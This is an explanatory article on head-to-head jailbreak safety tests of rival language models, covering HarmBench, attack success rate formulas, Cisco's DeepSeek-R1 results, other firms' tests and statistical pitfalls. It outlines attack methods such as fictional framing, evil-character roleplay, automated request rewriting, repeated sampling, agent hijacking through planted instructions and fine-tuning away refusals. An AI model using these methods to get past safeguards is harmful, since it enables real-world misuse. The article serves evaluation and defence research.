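# Head-to-head safety tests of rival AI models: what published comparisons measure and whether they push developers to improve

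## How a head-to-head safety test works and who publishes them

In a head-to-head safety test, testers send the same harmful requests or attacks to AI models from several developers and publish the results side by side. Most of the models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as for help building a weapon or breaking into a computer, and the test measures how often a model helps anyway. In the best-known case, the networking company Cisco reported in January 2025 that DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese start-up, had blocked none of 50 harmful requests.

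Outsiders' tests matter because developers publish few safety results themselves. Almost all leading developers report how their models score on tests of ability, but few report safety scores, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine of those had results published at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested more models in private, but customers cannot check that.

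### One test from start to finish

Suppose a tester wants to know which of four chatbots will write a scam text message. The message should look like it comes from a parcel company and direct the reader to a fake website to pay a small customs fee.

A test needs many requests, and Cisco and others have drawn on a public set called *HarmBench*. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) assembled its 510 requests, 400 in text alone and 110 with an image attached. They started from the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI and looked for requests that break laws or widely held norms. They tried to leave out anything with a common innocent use. For example, code that encrypts files is used by both security software makers and extortionists, so a model that writes it has not clearly done anything wrong. The parcel message would probably pass this filter, although a company that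 trains its staff to spot scams might have an honest use for it.

A request is also a poor measure of a model's danger if a search engine would answer it just as well. One of HarmBench's makers searched Google for answers to 20 requests from each of three collections. The searches answered about half of the requests from two older collections, but none of the HarmBench requests that come with a detailed context, such as a named person's age, job and voting history. Such realistic framing also makes attacks more likely to succeed, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026).

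Next the tester decides whether to use a jailbreak, a way of wording or framing a request so that a model gives help its developer trained it to refuse. Sending the parcel request as it stands tests whether the model refuses when asked directly. To jailbreak the model, the tester might instead ask for a scene in a novel in which a swindler reads the message aloud. Some testers write jailbreaks by hand, and others run a program that keeps rewriting the request until a version works. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain without rewriting. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) first sent 30 malicious computer-security requests without a jailbreak. It then tried 30 jailbreaks that anyone can find online and kept the most effective one for each model.

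CAISI also tests for agent hijacking. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email and a calendar. An attacker hijacks an agent by planting instructions in material it reads, so that it works for the attacker instead of its user.

The tester then sends the requests to every model and saves the answers. A chatbot normally picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and grant it later. Mazeika and colleagues specified that each model should always pick the most likely next word, which makes the answers repeatable.

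A grader, which can be a person or a program, then decides which answers count as harmful compliance, meaning that the model gave the harmful help, with or without a jailbreak. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues trained a language model as the grader and checked it against human judgements. They also tested it on answers that might fool a careless grader, such as one that starts with a refusal but then helps. Many graders from earlier work failed on such cases. Under HarmBench's rules, any clear attempt at the harmful task counts, so a clumsy, misspelt parcel scam counts as much as a convincing one. This separates a model's safeguards from its skill, but it also means that a high rate of harmful answers does not show that the answers would work. CAISI also measures the amount of relevant detail in each answer, because a jailbroken model may comply and still give nothing useful.

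The last step turns the grades into a rate for each model. The usual one is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the tester obtained a harmful answer, under a stated attack, number of tries and grader. Mazeika and colleagues define it for a single request, in slightly simplified notation, as

ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here y is the request, g the attack, and x₁ to x_N the N wordings that the attack produces. The model f answers each wording, and the grader c gives 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. If the tester tries five wordings of the parcel request and two of them work, the ASR for that request is 40%. The model's overall score is the average over all requests. Cisco instead reported the share of requests for which it found any jailbreak, and by that measure the parcel request counts as jailbroken. Two tests can therefore produce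 different percentages from identical answers, so comparing them takes some care.

### What a score depends on

A model can refuse harmful requests sent directly and still be easy to attack. *Security Stress Test*, by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, reports an extreme case. DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every harmful request that testers sent directly, but simple attacks succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every subject tested. A comparison based only on direct requests would have put this model at the top. Such a comparison is useful for showing what happens when a careless or impulsive user types the request outright, but it is a poor guide to robustness, which is how well safeguards hold when someone tries to get past them.

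Tests without strong attacks are also becoming less able to distinguish between models. Stanford HAI notes that most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1 on HELM Safety, a suite that combines five sets of safety tests. Nearly every model's score fell under attack in the separate jailbreak test of AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The kind of attack can also change how models rank. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco report, tested models with single messages and with longer conversations and got a different ranking from each.

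Tests also differ in which safeguards they cover. Model-level safeguards are refusals that the developer trains into the model. System-level safeguards are filters, classifiers and account checks that a company runs around its model. In the parcel example, the model might decline to write the message, or it might write it and a filter might delete the text before the user sees it. Filters can fail too, because a jailbroken model can write its answer in code, which a filter may not recognise. Still, a test that bypasses filters understates the protection on the finished product, while a test that includes them cannot show how well the developer trained the model. AILuminate rates some models with outside filters and others without, and Stanford HAI warns that the two groups "are not directly comparable".

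The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested four chatbots in spring 2026 while their system-level safeguards were active. The services denied requests, removed information and suspended accounts, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, but the auditors got past these measures with common techniques.

How the tester reaches the model also affects the score. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its owner's computers and is used through a service. In its GLM-5.2 test, CAISI queried the American models through such services, with the same filters the public gets. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers, without any filters their developers may use, and it cautions that a test through the developers' own services might turn out differently. The scores therefore reflect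 both how well the models were trained and whether filters were present. This is a fair way to compare what a malicious person can obtain, since that person can download the open-weight models too. But the test understates how easily those models can be misused, because someone who has the files can also remove the refusals altogether. For this reason, CAISI calls its results a lower bound on the ease of misuse.

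### Who publishes the tests, and what they gain

Security firms sell protection, and alarming test results show customers a need for it. Cisco wrote that its DeepSeek test used a method similar to the one in its AI Defense product, and it advised businesses to buy guardrails from third parties. This commercial interest is a reason to read the method closely, but not to dismiss the result. The test cost less than $50, so a sceptic with access to the same models could run a similar one.

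Government bodies have a public mandate and sometimes a national interest. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models and publish the results. It published its evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the report showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The later GLM-5.2 report is more balanced, finding that the Chinese model is probably more robust against hijacking than other open-weight models.

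Governments also test models privately. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave British government researchers prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models without guardrails, and that Anthropic gave American and British researchers access to its models and its jailbreak classifier. In May 2026 the US programme for testing unreleased models expanded to include Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft, according to Rozen and Godoy's *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*. Private testing can give a developer more useful information than a public score does, but it doesn't compare the developer's models with a rival's.

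Watchdogs and newsrooms usually test the finished product while posing as ordinary users. A shocking answer is more useful to them than a refusal because it gives a watchdog evidence for its campaign and a newsroom a story. GAO took a similar approach but had less reason to embarrass anyone. It named the four chatbots it tested (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) but labeled the results "Platform A" to "Platform D", so readers cannot tell which results belong to which chatbot.

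Some institutes publish report cards, or safety indexes, that grade a developer's policies and practices as well as the behaviour of its models. The Future of Life Institute publishes one, the AI Safety Index, twice a year, according to AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026). The institute also campaigns on AI under the slogan "Fighting for a human future", and low grades across the industry help that campaign.

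Developers also test their rivals' models. They have a reason to choose comparisons they win, and GAO observed in 2024 that companies may publish competitors' benchmark results beside their own to highlight where their models do better.

Comparisons across many models became easier in 2024. Before HarmBench, researchers who studied automated attacks had used at least nine different test set-ups, and their results rarely overlapped. Some of the main publications since then are:

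| Date | Publisher | What it compared |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Mazeika and colleagues | 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences |
| January 2025 | Cisco | DeepSeek-R1 and five American models |
| September 2025 | NIST | Three DeepSeek models and four American ones |
| May 2026 | Conley and Chang | Closed models, in single messages and in conversations |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 with American and other Chinese models |
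| July 2026 | Future of Life Institute | AI companies, in a new edition of the AI Safety Index |
| November 2026 | GAO | Four consumer chatbots, in a covert test |

### How publication could lead to a fix

A published score makes a model more robust only if several things happen in order. Someone must run a test, and people must notice the result. Customers, regulators or the developer's own staff must react to it. The developer must then expect to gain from fixing the weakness, and the fix must last. Any of these steps can fail, and later sections compare each one with the evidence.

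Safety test results sometimes get attention easily. Fortune (2025) covered Cisco's DeepSeek result within two days. Customers' reactions are harder to predict, because some want fewer refusals. One reader commented under Cisco's post that the lack of blocking and filtering "seems like a feature to me". A developer with many such customers may see little to gain from a fix, particularly if tighter safeguards also make the model refuse harmless requests (over-refusal).

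Hardening a model against attacks is at least technically possible. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model against a stream of automatically generated attacks, which took 16 hours on one machine with eight processors. The main attack used in training then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against a well-defended Meta model of the same size. The hardened model seemed to lose only a little general ability, scoring 6.0 on a test of conversation where a comparable model scored 6.5. But the protection was weaker against attacks unlike those used in training. A developer could exploit this to raise its score on a published test while leaving the model open to other attacks. HarmBench's rules forbid tuning a model on its test requests, but the requests are public, and GAO has warned that test questions can leak into training data.

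Even a real fix may not last. DeepSeek fixed a leak of the hidden instructions that steer its chatbot after researchers reported it, according to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*. But when FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a public jailbreak written for the previous model still worked unchanged. New attacks also keep appearing, and GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) concludes that safeguards need continuous development. The developer of an open-weight model cannot patch copies already released, so a later fix reaches only the people who choose to download the new version.

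## Automated jailbreak tests by security firms: the DeepSeek-R1 results

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out intermediate steps before answering. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming, and DeepSeek had apparently trained it for far less money. Security firms began publishing tests of its safeguards within days. Cisco published its test, conducted with the University of Pennsylvania, on 31 January.

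### How Cisco ran the test

The researchers drew 50 requests at random from the 400 text requests in HarmBench. The sample covered six of HarmBench's seven categories of harm, including cybercrime and misinformation. An automated program then searched for a jailbreak for each request. Cisco did not publish the program but described the work as an advance on Tree of Attacks with Pruning, an earlier method from the same team that uses one AI model to jailbreak another. Software sorted refusals from other answers, and people checked the jailbreaks.

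Cisco set each model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters its choice of words, to zero. This makes a model's answers more predictable but doesn't make the model more cautious. Cisco called zero "the most conservative setting", and ITPro, in *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm*, took that to mean that the models would follow their guardrails as strictly as possible. DeepSeek runs its own tests of R1 at a temperature of 0.6 because reasoning models tend to repeat themselves at zero, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company's paper on the model (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

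Cisco published the six success rates as a chart, and news outlets made a few errors when copying them. ITPro gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate as 26%, while Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gave the correct figure of 36%. ITPro also reported that the attack worked on 87.5% of cybercrime requests to Claude and about 26% of the rest. Those rates fit 7 of 8 requests and 11 of 42, which total 18 of 50, or 36%. TechRadar's *DeepSeek 'incredibly vulnerable' to attacks, research claims* attributed GPT-4o's 86% to "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that does not exist.

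| Model | Developer | Successful attacks out of 50 | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 48 | 96% | 86–99.5% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 43 | 86% | 73–94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 32 | 64% | 49–77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 18 | 36% | 23–51% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 13 | 26% | 15–40% |

These scores are out of date because all five developers have released newer models. In May 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on a later Cisco test of 15 closed models, in which single-message attacks succeeded between 2.2% and 64.9% of the time. Conley and Chang reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate. Cisco set up that test differently, so the two sets of rates cannot be used to measure progress.

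### What 50 requests can show

Fifty requests are a small sample, and a different sample from HarmBench would have given somewhat different rates. The 95% intervals in the table show which true success rates are compatible with each result. If the attack's true success rate against R1 were p, the chance of 50 successes in 50 attempts would be p⁵⁰. That chance falls to 2.5% when p is about 0.93, so the result is compatible with any true rate from about 93% up. For Llama, with 48 successes, the interval runs from about 86% to 99.5%, which includes almost all of R1's interval.

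A paired sign test gives a sharper comparison if every model faced the same 50 requests, as Cisco's description suggests. It uses only the requests on which two models behaved differently and gives the probability that chance alone would split them at least as unevenly. The attack worked on R1 every time, so R1 and Llama differ only on the two requests that Llama blocked. If each difference were equally likely to favor either model, both would favor the same one half the time, so p = 0.5. This is no real evidence that R1 was easier to jailbreak than Llama.

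GPT-4o blocked seven requests that R1 did not, and the same calculation gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁷, or about 0.016. That passes the usual 5% standard, but less comfortably because R1 had five rivals, any of which might have differed from it by chance. Gemini blocked 18 requests, which gives a p-value below 0.00001. Chance cannot plausibly explain R1's gap to Gemini, Claude or o1-preview.

The attack succeeded least often against o1-preview (13 times) and Claude (18 times). TechRadar correctly reported that o1-preview had the lowest rate, but the test does not establish that it was the hardest model to jailbreak. The evidence for o1-preview would be strongest if it blocked five requests that Claude granted and the two models did the same on all the others, but p would still be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. If Claude alone granted seven requests and o1-preview alone granted two, p would rise to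 about 0.18.

These figures account only for random variation in the sample of requests. They don't account for the choice of attack or the number of tries, which Cisco did not state. Either could change all six rates at once.

### How the press reported it

Cisco presented R1 as an exception, writing that its result "contrasts starkly with other leading models", which had shown "at least partial resistance". But Llama blocked only two requests. Cisco's post gave the rival models' attack success rates only in a chart, not in the text. One reader who checked the chart commented that Llama and GPT-4o "don't fare much better".

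Most headlines were about DeepSeek alone. *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found* (Tangermann) quoted Cisco's line about the stark contrast. *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) gave only o1-preview's 26% for comparison, which makes the gap look as wide as possible. It also wrongly described the test's 50 harmful requests as common jailbreak prompts, when the attack program had to find the jailbreaks.

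Some articles were more balanced than their headlines. Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an F in Safety From Researchers* mentioned that Llama had failed 96% of the time. CX Today's *Cisco Researchers Shred DeepSeek, Blast Its Safety and Security* acknowledged that R1 had not done considerably worse than Llama and GPT-4o. Techzine's *DeepSeek is unsafe and it's got nothing to do with China* separated the result from worries about Chinese influence and singled out Llama, but it counted OpenAI among the companies with robust guardrails. That description fit o1-preview but not GPT-4o, which failed 86% of the time.

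If publicity is supposed to make developers improve, this coverage was poorly targeted. It put pressure on DeepSeek and very little on Meta, although the test could not distinguish between their two models.

### Did cheap training weaken R1's safeguards?

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheaper training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". It named reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting things right; chain-of-thought, in which the model works in steps and checks itself; and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. Distillation can't explain R1's score because, as Cisco explained elsewhere in the post, DeepSeek used R1 as the larger model to train smaller ones.

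A reader commenting on Cisco's post suggested a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek had put little or no emphasis on safety. If so, R1's weakness would come from its developer's lack of effort on refusals rather than from the method used to teach it reasoning.

Cisco's comparison cannot separate these explanations because the six models differ in developer, size, training method and amount of safety work. ITPro noted that no direct evidence linked DeepSeek's methods to the result. Cisco's figures count against a general rule that reasoning weakens safeguards. Attacks succeeded least often against o1-preview, the other reasoning model, while the non-reasoning models Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o did nearly as badly as R1.

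Two other experiments also suggest that reasoning can help. In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more time to reason. The models became more robust against a variety of attacks they had not been trained to resist, with some important exceptions. Conley and Chang found that the ASR of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in longer conversations was 45 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode on than with it off. Both experiments tested finished models, so they don't show whether training a model to reason can weaken refusals it learned earlier.

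DeepSeek's own figures bear more directly on that. Guo and colleagues included a safety report in their paper, with some results from April 2025, after Cisco's test. They compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which the company built from the same base model without the focus on reasoning. When asked harmful questions directly, R1 gave unsafe answers 25% of the time and V3 18%. When the researchers added jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232 templates, R1's rate rose to 86% and V3's to 36%. The two models have the same base, so something DeepSeek did afterwards must have made R1 much more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

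That could be the reasoning training, as Cisco suspected, but the safety training may have differed too. DeepSeek built a program to score R1's answers as safe or unsafe, using 106,000 labelled examples. It used rewards based on such scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage. So DeepSeek did put real work into safety, but the work came late and may have been too little.

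Other firms' tests also point to a lack of hardening. Fortune (2025) reported that the security firm KELA jailbroke R1 with a well-known trick that asks the model to play an evil character. According to SecurityWeek, several firms found that R1 was vulnerable to old jailbreaks that developers had already addressed in other models. A developer can try known attacks on its model before release and train against them, but DeepSeek did this too little or not at all. Neglect therefore explains at least part of R1's weakness, whatever the reasoning training contributed.

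R1 may also have looked weaker because of how testers grade reasoning models. Guo and colleagues ran HarmBench on R1 without DeepSeek's filters and gave it a safety score of 35% when they counted its reasoning, but 58% when they hid it. Some of the harmful material was therefore in the reasoning. OpenAI does not show users o1's full reasoning, so graders cannot see any harmful material there. Cisco did not state whether it graded R1's reasoning or only its final answers.

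A developer could settle the matter by training two versions of one base model, one for reasoning and one not, giving both the same safety training, and then attacking them. A large laboratory could afford this, since Guo and colleagues put the computing cost of turning the base model into R1 at about $294,000.

### Other tests in the same weeks

Another security firm, Qualys, published *DeepSeek Failed Over Half of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI* (Bachwani, 2025), which opens by calling its subject DeepSeek's flagship reasoning model. Qualys actually tested a distilled version with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), whereas R1 itself has 671 billion.

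DeepSeek made the small model by training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 800,000 examples generated with R1. Guo and colleagues did not put these distilled versions through the reinforcement learning stage, in which R1 received its safety rewards. How often the small model refuses requests is therefore weak evidence of how often R1 does.

Qualys sent the small model 885 attacks of 18 types, and 58% succeeded. The sample is much larger than Cisco's, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, but the test did not measure R1 itself. Qualys also asked 891 questions without these jailbreaks, and the model failed 61% of them. Those questions covered 16 categories, including factual errors, profanity and encouraging too much reliance on AI, so many of the failures did not involve harmful compliance. Qualys tested no rival models. The most useful comparison would have been with the original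 Llama 3.1 8B, because it would have shown whether DeepSeek's distillation had made Meta's model less safe.

Enkrypt AI, a start-up in Boston, compared R1 with rival models in its *Red Teaming Report* (2025). The testers put harmful requests inside stories, or used a program that adjusted its wording in response to the model's answers. They obtained harmful content from R1 in 45% of tests. The report's main claim is that R1 was 11 times as likely as o1 to produce harmful output. It was six times as likely as Claude 3 Opus to do so, but only 2.5 times as likely as GPT-4o.

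Dividing 45% by these multiples gives rates of about 4% for o1, 7.5% for Claude 3 Opus and 18% for GPT-4o. When the lower rate is as small as o1's, a few answers can change the multiple a lot. If Enkrypt AI had sent each model 100 requests and o1 had given four harmful answers, two more would have cut the multiple from about 11 to 7.5 without any change in R1's results. Enkrypt AI did not give the number of requests in its text, so readers cannot work out how uncertain the multiples are.

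Enkrypt AI also chose different rivals for its four headline comparisons, and in three of them it picked the one that made R1 look worst. For insecure code, it compared R1 with o1, which did about four times better, and mentioned only in the body of the report that GPT-4o's result was similar to R1's. For bias, the summary said R1 was three times as biased as Claude 3 Opus, but not that it was about as biased as GPT-4o and o1. The exception was toxic language, where Enkrypt AI compared R1 with GPT-4o although Claude 3 Opus had done even better.

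Some of the example answers Enkrypt AI printed look mild. One response to a request about terrorist recruitment was titled as a guide to understanding and countering the tactics, and it described them in general terms. *DeepSeek-R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content* (2025), Enkrypt AI's article for the Cloud Security Alliance, describes this response as "a persuasive recruitment blog for terrorist organizations". Another example, categorized as insecure code, was a short program that stays in a computer's memory after it finishes, an old technique with many harmless uses. A few examples can't show how the grader treated the rest, but they give some reason to doubt the 45% figure.

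TechRadar's *Experts warn DeepSeek is 11 times more dangerous than other AI chatbots* broadened the claim further, from a comparison with one model in one category to danger in general. Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models* was more careful and called the evidence preliminary.

University researchers in Spain with no security product to sell ran a test in the same weeks. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) sent 1,260 unsafe requests to OpenAI's o3-mini and to a distilled 70-billion-parameter version of R1. They varied the requests' style and form of persuasion but used no program to search for jailbreaks. A language model graded the answers, and the researchers checked by hand the ones it marked as unsafe or uncertain. They confirmed 151 unsafe answers (12%) from the DeepSeek model and 15 (1.2%)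 from o3-mini.

This tenfold gap is close to Enkrypt AI's multiple, but it too needs a caveat. Arrieta and colleagues had early access to o3-mini through OpenAI's own service, which blocked 565 of the requests as policy violations, and they counted these as safe. They ran the DeepSeek model on their own server, which had no such filter. Without the blocked requests, o3-mini's rate rises to 15 out of 695, or 2.2%, and the gap shrinks to a little over fivefold. The true gap between the models could be smaller still, because the filter probably removed some of the requests that o3-mini was most likely to answer unsafely.

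The DeepSeek variant also did far better in this test than R1 did in Cisco's. Much of the difference between 12% and 100% presumably comes from Cisco's attack program, although the models were different too.

### Does an open-weight model have safeguards to break?

Some of Cisco's readers argued that the idea of jailbreaking didn't apply to R1. One wrote that an open model "has no jail to break", because its rules are in the licence and not hidden inside the model. Another argued that DeepSeek had meant R1 for research, not commercial use. On this view, Cisco had tested R1 for safeguards it was never supposed to have.

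R1 did refuse some harmful requests, though. Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives it 0.98 out of 1 on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 requests about dangers such as self-harm and illegal items. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97. On HarmBench, R1 scored only 0.47, but xAI's Grok-4, a closed model, did worse with 0.40. The rise from 25% to 86% in DeepSeek's own jailbreak test is further evidence that R1 had refusals, because jailbreaks would have made little difference to a model without them. Whatever DeepSeek intended, about 12 million people downloaded its chatbot within two days, according to TechRadar.

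The objection applies more strongly to determined criminals, who don't need a jailbreak because they can remove the refusals from a downloaded model. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) found that R1's guardrails were easy to remove. But it found the same was true of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, closed models that customers could retrain through the developer's service. Cisco's result is therefore most relevant to a business that wants to use R1 as released, for example to answer customers' questions, and needs to know whether the model will still refuse harmful requests when a customer tries to jailbreak it.

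DeepSeek's own service checks each user's message against a list of risky keywords and sends flagged conversations to DeepSeek-V3, which determines whether to withdraw the answer, so the service does not rely on those refusals. Guo and colleagues report that jailbreaks produced unsafe answers 4% of the time with this system and 86% without it. Cisco almost certainly got its 100% result from R1 without such a filter, which businesses that download the model have to add themselves.

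### What the security firms had to sell

The security firms sell filters of this kind. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, the start-up whose researchers ran the R1 test, in October 2024 and built its AI Defense product around the start-up's technology. Robust Intelligence had made what Cisco calls the industry's first AI firewall. Enkrypt AI recommended guardrails, continuous testing and monitoring, and offers a platform that detects, removes and monitors threats. Qualys ran its test with TotalAI, a product it had just launched, and ended its post by inviting readers to sign up for a demonstration.

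This interest helps to explain why so many firms tested the same model in the same fortnight. R1 was in the news, so a bad result would get coverage. The interest also shows in how the firms presented their findings, such as Enkrypt AI's choice of rivals and Qualys's use of the DeepSeek name for a small variant. Readers should rely on the full set of rates and give little weight to the comparison in a firm's headline.

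The firms did not necessarily exaggerate R1's basic weakness. A company that sells protection for every model gains from showing that they all need it, and Cisco's chart also reflected poorly on Meta and OpenAI. DeepSeek had an interest in showing that R1 was safe, yet it found much the same problem in its own jailbreak tests. It described R1's safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's, which fits its results for direct questions, where R1 gave unsafe answers 25% of the time and GPT-4o 22%. Under jailbreaks the rates were 86% and 30%, although GPT-4o was tested with any filters OpenAI runs and R1 had none.

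Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek gave similar advice, urging developers who build services on R1 to add a risk control system like the company's own. They also published the full instructions that DeepSeek gives to the reviewing model, so a business could build a comparable filter without buying one from a security firm.

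## When two attack success rates can be compared

The early tests of DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller variants produced attack success rates as far apart as 12% and 100%. The tests used different models, requests, attacks and graders, so nobody can tell from the figures alone how much of the spread came from the models.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, all at Microsoft, argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them.

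### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues compare a jailbreak test to a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the old one. Doctors use these figures to estimate how future patients will do. If the trial had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, the result would be useless, however many patients took part.

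An ASR is also an estimate. A tester who reports 65% for one model and 40% for another usually means that the first model would give more help to real attackers, which is a claim about requests and attacks the tester never tried. The formula for a single request given earlier can be extended to show what the number depends on:

ASR(Y, g, K, c; f) = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxₖ c(f(xᵢₖ), yᵢ), for k = 1 to K

As before, g is the attack, f the model and c the grader. Y is now a set of n requests, y₁ to yₙ, K is the number of tries at each request, and xᵢₖ is the wording that the attack produces for the k-th try at request yᵢ. Because the formula takes the maximum over the K tries, a request counts as a success if any one of them succeeds. A tester can therefore raise or lower the same model's score by changing the attack, the grader, the set of requests or the number of tries.

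According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two attack success rates can be compared if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the quantities behind the two rates be worth comparing. Two-year and three-year survival rates, for example, fail this condition. The second, measurement validity, requires that the requests and the grader capture what the tester set out to measure. To check either condition, readers need to know which answers count as harmful, which requests matter and what the attacker can do.

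Running the same test on both models does not guarantee a fair comparison. If one developer has trained its model on the test requests, that model's score no longer measures how it responds to new ones. A fair comparison also does not always require identical tests. Testing for toxic language in Canada would require different materials in English and French, but the same definition of toxicity could be used for both languages.

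These conditions are needed only to compare rates. A tester who gets one dangerous answer out of a model has found a weakness, whatever the attack success rate.

### How extra tries raise the score

Suppose a model gives harmful help 5% of the time in response to a certain request. If each try is independent, the chance that at least one of 30 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. For the same model and the same attack, a tester who allows one try would therefore report a success rate of 5%, while a tester who allows 30 would report about 79%.

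Which of two models is safer can also depend on how many times an attacker tries. Suppose model A always grants one request in ten and never grants the rest, while model B has a 5% chance of granting any request on each try. With one try per request, A scores 10% and B scores 5%. With 30 tries, A still scores 10% but B scores 79%.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this flaw in a published comparison. Huang and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded 89% of the time against a version of Llama 2, compared with 31% for an established attack. But their method collected 392 answers to each request and kept the one that looked most harmful, while the established attack got only one answer. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

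Huang and colleagues varied the settings that control how a model picks its words, such as temperature, and concluded that some settings made models more vulnerable. Much of the attack's apparent power came from trying each request many times. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, the success rate for a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The rate for the best of 49 tries rose with temperature because the successes were spread over more requests.

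Repeating a plain request can work about as often as a sophisticated jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same model with about 50 tries each, and the best method reached 88%. The two teams used different graders, so the five-point difference between these results means little, but most of the other jailbreak methods scored below 60%.

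Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, got a similar result at an ordinary temperature. They sent Llama 2 7B 50 harmful requests once each, and it complied with none. When they sent each request 100 times, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 50% of them, by their strictest grader. One of the researchers read the answers without formal criteria and estimated the figure at roughly 42%. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence about what a user could get by repeating the request.

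They also showed that changing the number of tries can reverse a ranking of attacks. On a small model called Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 tries, while one that wraps it in a science-fiction story succeeded 32% of the time with one try. With up to five tries each, the story attack succeeded 66% of the time and the rewriting attack 16%. The new limit also cut the number of starting points for rewriting from five to one, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

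Testers also differ in how they combine results from several jailbreaks. For each model, CAISI used whichever of its 30 jailbreaks worked best overall. The resulting score can be lower than if CAISI had counted a request as a success whenever any of the 30 worked, but not higher.

A tester can avoid some of this confusion by putting the number of tries in the name of the measure. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a model's safeguards break "within one attempt". For requests about chemical weapons, that chance is 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026. If every try were independent and every request equally hard, the chance of at least one break in 30 tries would be about 83% and 34%. Real requests vary in difficulty, so the true figures would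 probably be lower, but someone who keeps trying could still break the safeguards of a model with a 1.4% rate.

### Harmless requests and mistaken graders

A high ASR can also mean that the requests were not harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to break the usage policies of large AI companies, and models granted between 31% and 52% of them without any jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one of these requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps and another asked how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Of the ten requests about political activity, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's ban, but many of those successes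 may have been answers that the policy permitted.

The same problem affects comparisons between topics. If a model gives more harmful answers about politics than about crime, the reason may be that the political requests were milder.

Graders add errors of their own. If the true success rate is α, the rate that a grader reports for single tries will on average be

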